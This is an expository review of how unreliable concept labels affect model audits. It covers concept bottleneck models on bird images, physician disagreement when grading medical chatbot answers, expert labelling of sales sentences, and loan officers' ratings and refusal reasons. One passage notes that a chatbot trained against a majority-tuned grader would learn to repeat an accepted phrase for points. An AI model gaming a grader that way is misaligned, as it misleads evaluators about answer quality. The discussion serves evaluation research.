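Good concept labels and confident corrections are still not enough if a score named "wing colour" depends on something other than the wing. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found early signs of this by mapping the pixels that influenced each concept score. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. They warned, however, that such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

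They also trained knee models with only one concept each. The jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, depending on the concept, while a formula given the radiologist's label for the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The models' single scores must have contained information beyond that concept.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of this extra information on CUB. They first measured how much the concepts alone reveal about the species by training classifiers on the workers' per-photograph labels, without the photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is an estimate from noisy labels, not a strict limit, since a model might detect real shades of colour that a yes/no label leaves out. It was also measured differently from the accuracy ceiling for Derm7pt, which came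 from a lookup table scored on the same images used to build it.

This test excluded the species-level labels because each species has its own combination of concepts, so a lookup table from concepts to species would name every bird correctly. A model that recognises the species can also fill in all 112 concepts without looking for them, including the colour of a tail that is outside the picture. A model that reported only what the workers saw would match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, while the standard models match them about 95% of the time. A careful observer would probably do better than 82%, since the workers made mistakes, but still could not see a tail outside the picture. Near-perfect concept accuracy on this benchmark is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is inferring concepts from the species.

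Saralajew and colleagues then trained probes to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. If the model does better than the probe, it probably uses information that isn't in the scores. With species-level labels, the concept embedding model was right 76.9% of the time and the probe 69.7%. With per-photograph labels, the gap was wider, at 67.5% against 52.2%. Probes that read the model's longer lists of numbers nearly closed both gaps, so those lists contained most of the missing information. For the ordinary bottleneck model, the gaps were only 3.6 points and 1 point, respectively. An auditor reading the concept scores would see most of the information the ordinary model uses, but might not know what the scores mean.

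To find out where the information in the scores came from, they used a BagNet on photographs 224 pixels wide. Most image networks combine evidence from the whole photograph, but a BagNet computes each local feature from one small square patch, so a score for wing colour can't draw on the head and the wing at once.

| Area behind each local feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
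|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the workers' labels did, so much of the extra accuracy seems to come from evidence spread over the bird or the background. Some of this evidence may be legitimate, because a wing's shape doesn't fit in a patch that small. Saralajew and colleagues point out that changing the network may also have had effects besides making the patches smaller. When they trained the 33-pixel model jointly to predict concepts and species, the probe's accuracy rose to 55% but concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

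Even when a concept's score comes from a small patch of the photograph, that patch may be on the wrong part of the bird. The researchers checked whether each concept's highest score came from within about 34 pixels of the body part it names. With species-level training labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is often the easiest way to tell species apart, so if every bird of a species has the same labels, the model can use the head to predict the colour of the belly.

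In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases, so the model was responding to the blurred part even though its concept scores hardly changed. The patch model's scores fell sharply, by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of this drop was due to the head, where blurring lowered the relevant scores by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

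Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, but their results suggest how an intervention could mislead an auditor. Suppose an auditor sees that a bird's wing isn't yellow and corrects the model's "yellow wing" score. If the model treats "yellow wing" as a sign of the species' head, this correction also changes its evidence about the head. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models with high concept accuracy could still mix the internal evidence for several concepts. Models that kept this evidence better organised were less sensitive to the background and responded more to corrections.

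### Random flips and expert disagreement

Language models can also supply concept labels, and their errors differ from random flips. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label each CUB species using the existing concepts. Its labels agreed with the human ones 21.8% of the time, by a measure they don't define, yet a model trained on them named 68.5% of the birds correctly, 5.8 points below the original. Models that label individual photographs vary widely in accuracy. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Grounding DINO scored 0.97 for precision (how many of its labels were right) and 0.90 for recall (how many of the right labels it found) on CUB, while CLIP scored 0.53 and 0.58. A bottleneck model trained with CLIP's help named birds almost as well as one trained on human labels, although its concept scores matched the human labels far less closely. *Uncertainty-aware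 Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) chooses a confidence threshold for machine-made labels with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers how relevant, complete and varied the chosen concepts are on average, as measured by other models, but not whether a person would see them in the photograph.

ChatGPT's labels mostly disagreed with the human ones, but using them reduced performance by only 5.8 points, compared with 16.6 when 10% of labels were flipped at random. ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so even the wrong ones were consistent enough for the model to learn, whereas random flips give similar photographs contradictory labels.

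Expert disagreement probably lies in between. Suppose one dermatologist finds streaks in 300 of 1,000 images, and a stricter colleague accepts all but the 100 faintest. They disagree on 10% of the images. Flipping 10% of the first dermatologist's labels at random would instead change about 30 images with streaks to "absent" and 70 without streaks to "present", including some very clear cases. A model would have trouble learning from those labels, but it could learn the stricter dermatologist's labels because they follow a rule. It would then score highly against her labels and worse against the first dermatologist's, even though neither had made a mistake.

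More data helps with random errors. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If 20% of the labels for one species and one concept were wrong at random, the chance of a majority being wrong would be about 1 in 20,000. But if most workers labeled rufous bellies as red, the majority label would also be red.

How experts divide the work also matters. A model trained on SkinCon can learn the habits of its one labeller. But if the four dermatologists who divided the South Indian photographs among themselves had different thresholds, similar photographs could have different labels with nothing in the model's input to explain the difference. Those errors would be closer to the random flips.

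Park and colleagues also tested less uniform errors. They scrambled labels within groups such as wing colour and flipped neighbouring concepts on the list together. Accuracy fell about as much as with independent flips. In another test, they corrupted the concepts only where the species label was also wrong, and uncertainty still helped identify the damaged concepts. The scrambling resembles the confusion between red and rufous, but none of these tests simulates a rater who always uses the same cutoff, or raters who agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones.

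Some of the findings should still apply to expert labels. Average concept accuracy will hide failures whenever most concepts are absent, as they are in SkinCon. Correcting a concept can't repair an f that learned the wrong relationship between concepts and diagnosis. The shortcut through the bird's head probably has a medical counterpart too. The 14 dermatologists who labelled melanoma images knew the diagnosis. If they marked features because melanomas usually have them, a model could learn to predict those features from other signs of melanoma.

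The sizes of the losses are much less likely to carry over, and the remedies have not been tested on this kind of disagreement. A model trained on a strict dermatologist's consistent labels may be certain about the images her colleagues would dispute, so correcting its least certain concepts would miss them. Experts may also disagree about which value to enter. To test this, several experts would have to label the same training images, and researchers would train one model on each expert's labels and score every model against every expert. None of these bird experiments did that, and CUB can't be used for it because only one crowd worker labeled each photograph.

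## Physicians grading chatbot answers against written criteria

Unlike CUB, HealthBench includes tens of thousands of cases that two or more experts graded. OpenAI released it in 2025 to test medical chatbots, and the experts are physicians. They read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it has a particular property, much as CUB's raters did with images.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

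HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a message from the user. The model under test writes a reply, and a grader decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. Criteria for desirable content carry up to 10 points, and criteria for errors and risks carry down to −10. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for one conversation:

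score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

The model's overall score is its average score across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. OpenAI uses the language model GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Each criterion names something a physician can recognise in an answer, so an auditor can use the criteria as a concept vocabulary for describing what a model gets wrong. Most of them apply to only one conversation, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern. The 34 "consensus criteria" are more useful for an audit because they apply to many conversations. They cover behaviour such as asking for missing information or referring emergencies to hospital.

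In one conversation in the test, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks when to take her sertraline, an antidepressant, to feel less groggy. A criterion deducts 10 points if the answer recommends a specific change to her dosing schedule without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first. Suppose a chatbot replies that many people take sertraline in the evening and that she could raise this at her next appointment. Two physicians who differ only in their thresholds for applying the criterion could grade this reply differently. One might read it as general information. The other might expect a tired patient to act on it that night, and might not accept "at your next appointment" as consulting first.

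The physicians who wrote the criteria for this conversation had already disagreed. Another criterion *awards* 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses if fatigue builds up. An answer that suggests this without mentioning the psychiatrist meets both criteria and scores −3. The list also gives 5 points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and deducts 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, attribute such conflicts to merging several physicians' lists. Their reviewers changed the 7 points to −10 and resolved the caffeine conflict with a daily limit. Other faults were simple mistakes, such as deducting 8 points for sound advice on what to do as the ambulance arrives. About a third of the 67 items the reviewers flagged had faults that came from the original HealthBench.

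### How often physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 grades by 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one chatbot answer with one of the 34 consensus criteria. About 94% of cases have exactly two graders, and none has more than five.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of all grades, so some agreement would occur by chance. These two rates imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.37 and an AC1 of about 0.65. Physicians seem to agree more on whether an answer is correct overall. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), their average kappa for that judgment was 0.61, although the questions and chatbots were different.

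Disagreement in HealthBench was fairly similar across topics. It was highest for criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for hedging (19.2%), which is about expressing the right degree of uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas then attributed 2.4% of the variance, a measure of how much the grades differ, to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to neither. The physician's share is small because few physicians were consistently lenient or strict. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

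The 81.8% remainder includes some agreement as well as disagreement. The calculation has no separate term for the case, so the remainder includes the difference between answers that everyone thinks are good and answers that everyone thinks are bad. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two physicians' grades is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so it averages about 0.225. The variance between physicians grading the same case is half of that, about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.181. General leniency accounts for 2.4 of those 62 percentage points.

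| Source of variance in the grades | Published share | Share after dividing the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's general leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases on which physicians agree | – | about 22% |
| Physicians differing over a particular case | – | about 60% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | – |

The remaining 60% could come from consistent differences of opinion, such as a physician who would always reject "at your next appointment", or from physicians who would grade the same answer differently on another occasion. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show which. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw a biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent when grading chatbot answers, there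 is no explanation to find for much of the 60%.

### What predicts disagreement

Missing information was the clearest predictor of disagreement. For part of the data, other physicians had already recorded whether the user's message left something uncertain and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
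| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out details or phrased the question ambiguously. Two physicians who have to guess the missing details may well guess differently. Physicians did not disagree more when medicine itself had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit this.

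Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Any single yes/no outcome is hard to predict, so a difference in rates can explain little of the variation and still matter over thousands of cases. If adding the missing details lowered the disagreement rate from 28% to 13%, it would remove more than half of the disagreement on those cases. Nobody has tested this, and the comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant. Some of the gap may exist because physicians grade answers to vague questions against criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the chatbot asked for enough context.

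Disagreement also varied with the quality of the answer. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest share of "met" grades (under half) and on 1.9% in the group where nearly all grades were "met". Much of this difference is arithmetic, because nearly unanimous grades can contain little disagreement. A smaller effect remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case itself from the measure of quality.

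Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Three language models sorted the criteria into these types, with only moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa 0.43). The medical specialty of the question made little difference. Grading within one's own specialty had no detectable effect, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. A formula using the length and wording of the texts predicted disagreement with an AUC of 0.58, and one using a language model's numerical summary of the whole case did no better than chance. An auditor therefore can't yet use software to pick out the answers that need a third physician.

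### When a difference between two models is large enough

GPT-4.1 produces the official scores, so disagreement between physicians does not directly affect them. But that disagreement suggests how much a score could change with another qualified grader. In the Japanese study, two physicians graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Their scores for a conversation differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks.

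None of these studies gives a minimum gap between two models beyond which disagreement among graders stops mattering. That gap depends on how the graders differ. If the differences are random, they average out, and over 5,000 conversations even a difference of 0.235 per conversation would shrink to less than one percentage point. A stricter grader lowers the average no matter how many conversations there are, but this doesn't distort a comparison if the same grader scores both models and is equally strict with both.

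Graders can differ greatly in strictness. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a physician panel scored the same answers about 7 points higher than language models did using the same criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, compared GPT-5.1 with two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A 10-point gap between two models may therefore reflect only the graders' strictness if different graders scored them. Rankings were more stable than scores, with GPT-5.1 and a grader trained on physicians' labels sharing two of their top three models and four of their top five.

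Even with a single grader, strictness may not affect all models equally. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between their two physician groups as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement ranged from 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's. Answers with low agreement were often plausible overall but left details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit. A physician who gives credit for implied advice will favour models that write this way.

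Models are hardest to tell apart on the consensus criteria, which are the ones with published disagreement rates. In an OpenAI chart of seven models from 2025 or earlier, scores on the full test ranged from 32.0 to 59.8, but six of the seven models scored within about 4 points of each other on the consensus criteria.

A benchmark can rank models consistently and still produce wrong findings about individual concepts, and an audit consists mostly of such findings. Hisada and colleagues found that a literal Japanese translation of HealthBench and their adapted version ranked 18 models in nearly the same order. But on identical answers, the grader's verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it regraded unchanged criteria. In a case about chest pain, the translated criterion required the Brazilian ambulance numbers. None of 54 answers met it, while 48 met the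 adapted version, which required the Japanese number. An auditor using the translation would have reported that models fail to send people with chest pain to hospital.

### Graders tuned to the physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grades against physicians' grades and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. A grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. When two physicians give opposite grades, a grader can match only one of them, which limits its macro-F1. But at the published rates, a grader that was right on every undisputed case and matched one physician on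 each disputed case would be right on about 89% of grades, and its macro-F1 could reach about 0.86.

Developers can raise a grader's agreement with physicians by training it on their labels. When Zheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its macro-F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.844 against a group made up mostly of residents, who are still in specialist training, and from 0.771 to 0.808 against a more senior group. The trained grader matched each group better than the groups matched each other, which averaged 0.772. This is possible because training averages out individual quirks, much as the bird models averaged out some of the crowd workers' mistakes. But training also widened the gap between the grader's scores against the two groups from 0.011 to 0.036, because its agreement with the mostly resident group rose more.

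Tuning a grader to the majority also hides disputes. Suppose three in five physicians would accept "at your next appointment" as advice to consult the psychiatrist first. A grader tuned to the majority accepts it every time. A model that always uses the phrase then scores 100% on that requirement, although physicians would on average accept only 60% of its answers. If developers use the same grader to train the model, they will reward the phrase. In HealthBench, most disputed cases have no majority, because one physician said "met" and the other "not met". Someone would have to break the tie, and the grader would learn that person's threshold.

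Reports that automated graders outperform physicians need care, because the two may have been scored against different labels. Hisada and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.851 for the best of nine automated graders and 0.756 for two physicians, but they scored the graders against final labels that a panel had settled after discussion, and the physicians against each other. Against the final labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though this comparison favors them because their own grades went into those labels. A fairer comparison uses 52 of the conversations for which HealthBench has grades from separate physicians. There, the automated graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 that those physicians reached with each other.

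Agreeing with physicians on the criteria also doesn't help a grader catch errors that no criterion covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into answers and had several language models grade both versions against HealthBench's criteria. For each grader, the corrupted answer scored no lower than the original in most pairs.

### One label for a sentence that fits several categories

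HealthBench's physicians make a separate decision about each criterion. In a study of sales documents, experts had to choose one category for a whole sentence, and this created disagreements of its own. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, worked with experts in procurement, which is how organisations choose what to buy. The experts wanted to sort sentences from brochures and offers by the reason they give for buying:

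- performance and efficiency,
- user experience and brand value,
- obligation and safety,
- no reason at all.

Five experts labelled 389 different sentences, plus 111 repeats to test their consistency. Agreement between the experts was about 0.28, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Individual experts gave repeated sentences the same category 71% to 90% of the time. Many of the sentences were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

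One sentence describes a role as improving farm performance while promoting sustainable local agriculture. Three experts chose performance and two chose user experience and brand value. Both choices are reasonable because the sentence gives two reasons. The crowd workers who called a belly red or rufous were using two words for one colour, whereas this sentence contains two things to label and the experts could choose only one. More expertise or a more careful reading would not resolve the disagreement.

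To find such sentences, Rair and colleagues used nine yes/no criteria, three for each of the persuasive categories, such as whether the sentence mentions a financial gain, a better working environment or a legal requirement. The experts helped write the criteria, but five language models did the scoring, on 4,699 sentences from 65 documents, most of them in French. At least one model found at least one criterion in 1,951 sentences, and 44.6% of these met criteria from two or more categories. When the researchers counted a criterion only if three of the five models found it, the share was still 36.4%.

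They then checked whether the experts disagreed over the same pairs of categories that the models found together. The percentages below are out of the experts' sentences in which the models found at least one criterion.

| Pair of categories | Models found both | Experts used both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance / user experience | 83.8% | 37.5% |
| Performance / obligation | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| User experience / obligation | 50.7% | 14.9% |

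The experts disagreed mostly where the categories overlap most. All five agreed on a sentence about data processing under European privacy law, for which the models found only criteria for obligation and safety. When experts changed their minds on repeated sentences, it was also mostly in the complex cases. Carelessness would probably have spread the disagreements more evenly, so the category scheme is a better explanation, though some slips surely occurred too.

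It is plausible that the experts saw the same two reasons in the farm sentence and only disagreed about which mattered more, but the study can't confirm this because they never scored the nine criteria. Some of the overlap may also come from the loose definition of "perceived quality", a criterion for user experience that covers any positive effect on the surroundings or the user. The models found it in 95% of the sentences in which they found an operational benefit, a criterion for performance. A stricter definition would make the two categories look more separate. The loose definition would still be a fault in the scheme, but a different one from forcing a single choice.

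Rair and colleagues separate these faults because they need different fixes. The models often split three to two on whether a sentence described a "mandatory requirement", which could mean required by law, by contract or in practice. A clearer definition could fix that. For sentences that give two reasons, the scheme has to allow two labels or include a rule for which reason takes priority. The experts preferred a single label because their purchasing process requires one, so they would need the rule.

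Rewriting a criterion can also move the ambiguity to another criterion. "Reputation" had covered both certificates, which a reader can verify, and a generally positive image. The experts separated the two and merged the positive image with perceived quality. The new criterion for certificates was precise but applied to only 1.8% of sentences. The models agreed less on the merged criterion than they had on perceived quality alone. Of the sentences that at least one model marked "yes", the share that all the models marked "yes" fell from 44.9% to 34.1%.

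When experts must choose a single label, the audit depends on whose priorities produced the labels. If a classifier labels the farm sentence "user experience", a majority vote counts this as an error, even though two of the five experts chose the same label. An auditor could then report that the classifier fails to detect performance claims, when it only ranked the two reasons differently from the majority.

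HealthBench mostly avoids this problem by scoring criteria separately, but some of its criteria combine several requirements. The grader is instructed to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfies every part. If a criterion requires both advice to see a doctor and the warning signs, an answer that gives only the advice gets the same "not met" as one that gives neither. A physician who gives credit for the main point will disagree with one who follows the wording. Some of the Japanese physicians dealt with this by splitting such criteria in two.

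## Loan officers and the reasons for refusing credit

A loan officer reads an application and judges whether the applicant is likely to repay. For a small business, the application may include its accounts, reports from visits to the shop and the owner's home, and a credit bureau report on earlier loans. Along the way, the officer makes narrower judgments, such as "income insufficient" or "weak business". An auditor can use these as concepts, for instance to check whether a lending model makes more mistakes on businesses that officers consider weak.

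Even "income insufficient" requires judgment, because officers need a threshold and, where accounts are unreliable, must also decide how much of the stated income to believe. "Weak business" combines several facts, and one officer may worry most about a shop that opened last year while another worries more about an old shop with low sales.

### Two hundred officers and 676 loan files

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) tested how pay affects such judgments. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, with a median of ten years' experience. A large Indian lender supplied 676 real applications for unsecured business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000, all from new customers. The lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers saw only what the lender had known when it decided.

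In each session, an officer assessed six files. Four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had fallen at least 60 days behind, and one from an applicant the lender had refused. The officers did not know this mix. They rated each applicant from 0 to 100 on 15 criteria covering personal, management, business and financial risk, with higher ratings for safer applicants. They then approved or refused the loan. The officers made 14,675 decisions in total.

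The task was hard. Officers made the right decision 64% of the time, counting refusal as right for both borrowers who defaulted and applicants the lender had turned down. Approving every file would have been right 67% of the time. The ratings still contained useful information, because loans that later went bad had significantly lower ratings.

### How pay changed the ratings

The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. Pay depended on the lending decisions but never on the ratings, and the researchers reminded the officers of this. Another version of the paper, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), gives results for two more schemes, which paid a bonus only if an approved loan was repaid. The table uses the figures from that version, with payments in rupees per decision. The median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at work.

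| Pay scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved, then default | Refused | Average gain from approving | Loans approved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 72% | – |
| Penalty for defaults | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 69% | 0.01 |
| Bonus for every approval | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 84% | 0.01 |
| Small repayment bonus | 50 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 81% | 0.16 |
| Large repayment bonus | 100 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 83% | 0.30 |

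The average gain is what an officer could expect from approving a random file instead of refusing it, given that four of the six borrowers repaid. The last column is in standard deviations of about 16 rating points and adjusts for how generously each officer usually rates and how well each file usually does.

The bonus for every approval raised approvals by about 8 percentage points after adjustment. Cole and colleagues also conclude that it inflated the ratings, which were 0.145 standard deviations higher than under baseline pay. But the difference fell to 0.006 after adjusting for individual officers and files, so the larger figure may only reflect which officers and files fell under the scheme.

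The repayment bonuses provide better evidence. They raised ratings by about 2.5 and 4.7 points, even after adjustment. Under the larger bonus, personal and management ratings rose about as much as business and financial ones.

Cole and colleagues suggest three explanations. Officers may look less hard for warning signs when approving costs them nothing, they may not want to approve a loan they have rated badly, or they may persuade themselves that a profitable approval is also a safe one. Officers on the repayment bonuses opened about as many sections of each file as those on baseline pay, though they may have read the sections less carefully. This counts somewhat against the first explanation.

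An officer's bonus scheme can therefore affect how they label an application, even if they aren't paid for the label itself. Suppose a bank calls an application "weak" if its rating is below 60. If ratings followed a bell curve with the baseline scheme's average and spread, about 25% of applications would be weak. A 4.7-point rise in the average would reduce that to about 16%. An auditor comparing a model's errors on "weak" applications before and after a change in bonuses would therefore be comparing different groups. Having officers rate the same files twice would not reveal the problem if their bonus scheme was the same both times.

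### How far officers agreed on the same file

Many officers rated each file, so Cole and colleagues could measure how much they disagreed. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a file's ratings divided by their average. Files with more disagreement were more likely to default, and officers who faced a penalty for defaults tended to approve files with less disagreement. Cole and colleagues don't report the average coefficient in the main text. They do say there that more than 100 officers rated each loan, but 14,675 decisions on 676 files is only about 22 per file.

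The published regressions give a rough upper limit on how often officers agreed about the final decision. One of them predicts approval from the file, the officer and the pay scheme. Together, these explained 16% of the variation in approvals, or 21% in the 2012 version. If officers always agreed, the file alone would explain all of it. Fleiss' kappa is roughly the share that the file explains by itself, so it was probably no higher than about 0.2. Officers approved three-quarters of loans, so at that kappa two officers would give the same verdict on at most about 70% of files, compared with 62.5% by chance. The different pay schemes may have added to the disagreement, since the regression removes only their average effect.

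The same calculation is less informative about the ratings. File, officer and pay scheme explained about 60% of the variation in ratings of business and financial risk, but much of that could come from some officers consistently giving higher ratings than their colleagues.

Neither version of the paper reports how often officers agreed on a single criterion, as distinct from the decision to lend, though the 15 ratings would be enough to calculate it. *Expertise in Credit Granting*, Andersson's 2001 dissertation on Swedish lenders, sets out to study how they gather and process information, what attributes expert credit analysts have, and how lenders regard collateral and decision software. Its stated topics don't include whether lenders agree about the same borrower. An auditor who wants to use "weak business" as a concept should therefore measure agreement on it herself, with officers on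 the same pay scheme. She should also collect the labels before the officers decide on the loan, because an officer who has already refused it may call the business weak to justify the refusal.

### The duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes of this duty. Having to give reasons should make lenders less likely to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short so that they can improve their record or correct an error in it.

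According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. This duty remains in force, although in 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying it to complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B.

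Sample forms issued with the regulation include a checklist of reasons for refusal. Two of them, insufficient income for the amount of credit requested and excessive obligations in relation to income, can easily apply to the same facts. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month, already pays $1,200 a month on other loans, and asks for one that would add $600 a month. The lender allows total payments of up to half of income, or $1,500, so she would be $300 over the limit. One officer ticks "income insufficient" and another ticks "excessive obligations". They agree on every number and on the refusal, and both reasons are true, because either a higher income or smaller debts would have kept her within the limit.

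An auditor counting refusals for insufficient income would get different totals depending on which officer filled in the forms. She could allow both labels or set a rule for choosing between them, as with the sales sentence about farm performance and sustainability.

### Deriving a reason from a model

When a model makes the decision, someone has to translate its score into reasons. This is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns a number of points. The commentary gives two example methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants at or slightly above the passing score or of all applicants. Lenders may use other methods.

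The main reason for refusing an applicant credit can depend on which approved applicants she is compared with, even when her application and the model stay the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who has a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and is using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who just passed, her main disadvantage is the delinquency. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories are more like hers, her main disadvantage is her use of revolving credit, because they use only 27% of their limits on average.

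In many machine-learning models, a factor has no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the rest of the application. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using an existing technique, baseline Shapley, to select the reasons for such models' refusals. It starts from an approved reference profile and switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because a factor's effect can depend on the order of the switches, the method averages it over all possible orders. The factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

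Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the passing score, because it shows the applicant what she needed to qualify. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example uses a stronger profile, with every factor at a favourable 75th percentile.

A lender could also ask how much a factor reveals about the risk of default once the rest of the record is known. Sudjianto and Burakov call this conditional weight of evidence and define it for factor j as

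W_j = log odds of default given the whole record − log odds of default given the record without j.

If the default risk is 10% without the information on revolving credit and 20% with it, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is log 2.25, or 0.81. An input can strongly affect a model's score and still have almost no weight of evidence. For example, if a record contains two copies of the same delinquency flag, each has a weight of zero because the other already gives the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore don't treat the weight of evidence as a reason for refusal, since a reason has to explain the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of those who passed.

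### Conflicting tests of a faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on the case in question. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them in a common form and prove that three can disagree about which of two explanations of the same output is more faithful.

Two of the three apply to an explanation that simply lists factors, as a refusal notice does. Let s(x) be the model's score for the outcome it is explaining, here refusal, and let R be the listed factors. The tests are

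comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

A high comprehensiveness value means the score drops sharply without the listed factors. A low sufficiency value means those factors alone are enough to keep the score high. The third test, infidelity, is for explanations that give each factor a number, and it measures how well those numbers predict changes in the score.

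Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests conflict because an explanation doesn't specify exactly what is being claimed. A list of two factors could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. The tests check different claims, so there is no single correct test. A lender or auditor has to choose one and justify the choice by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it.

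### One refused application

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an application that has four adverse factors. The score is the log odds of default, so a higher score means a higher risk. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (use of the credit limit) add 4, but only when they occur together. The applicant scores 9.5 above the reference profile. The notice has room for two reasons.

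| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Drop in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect of 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2, because whichever switches second adds all 4. The notice then lists delinquency and inquiries. But if the reasons are the factors whose correction would help this applicant most, the notice should list credit history and utilisation.

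Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference. Correcting the delinquency alone would lower the applicant's score to 6.5 above the reference, and the lender would still refuse her, whereas correcting utilisation alone would lower it to 5.5 and she would get the loan. If the utilisation figure is a reporting error, the Shapley notice gives her no reason to check it.

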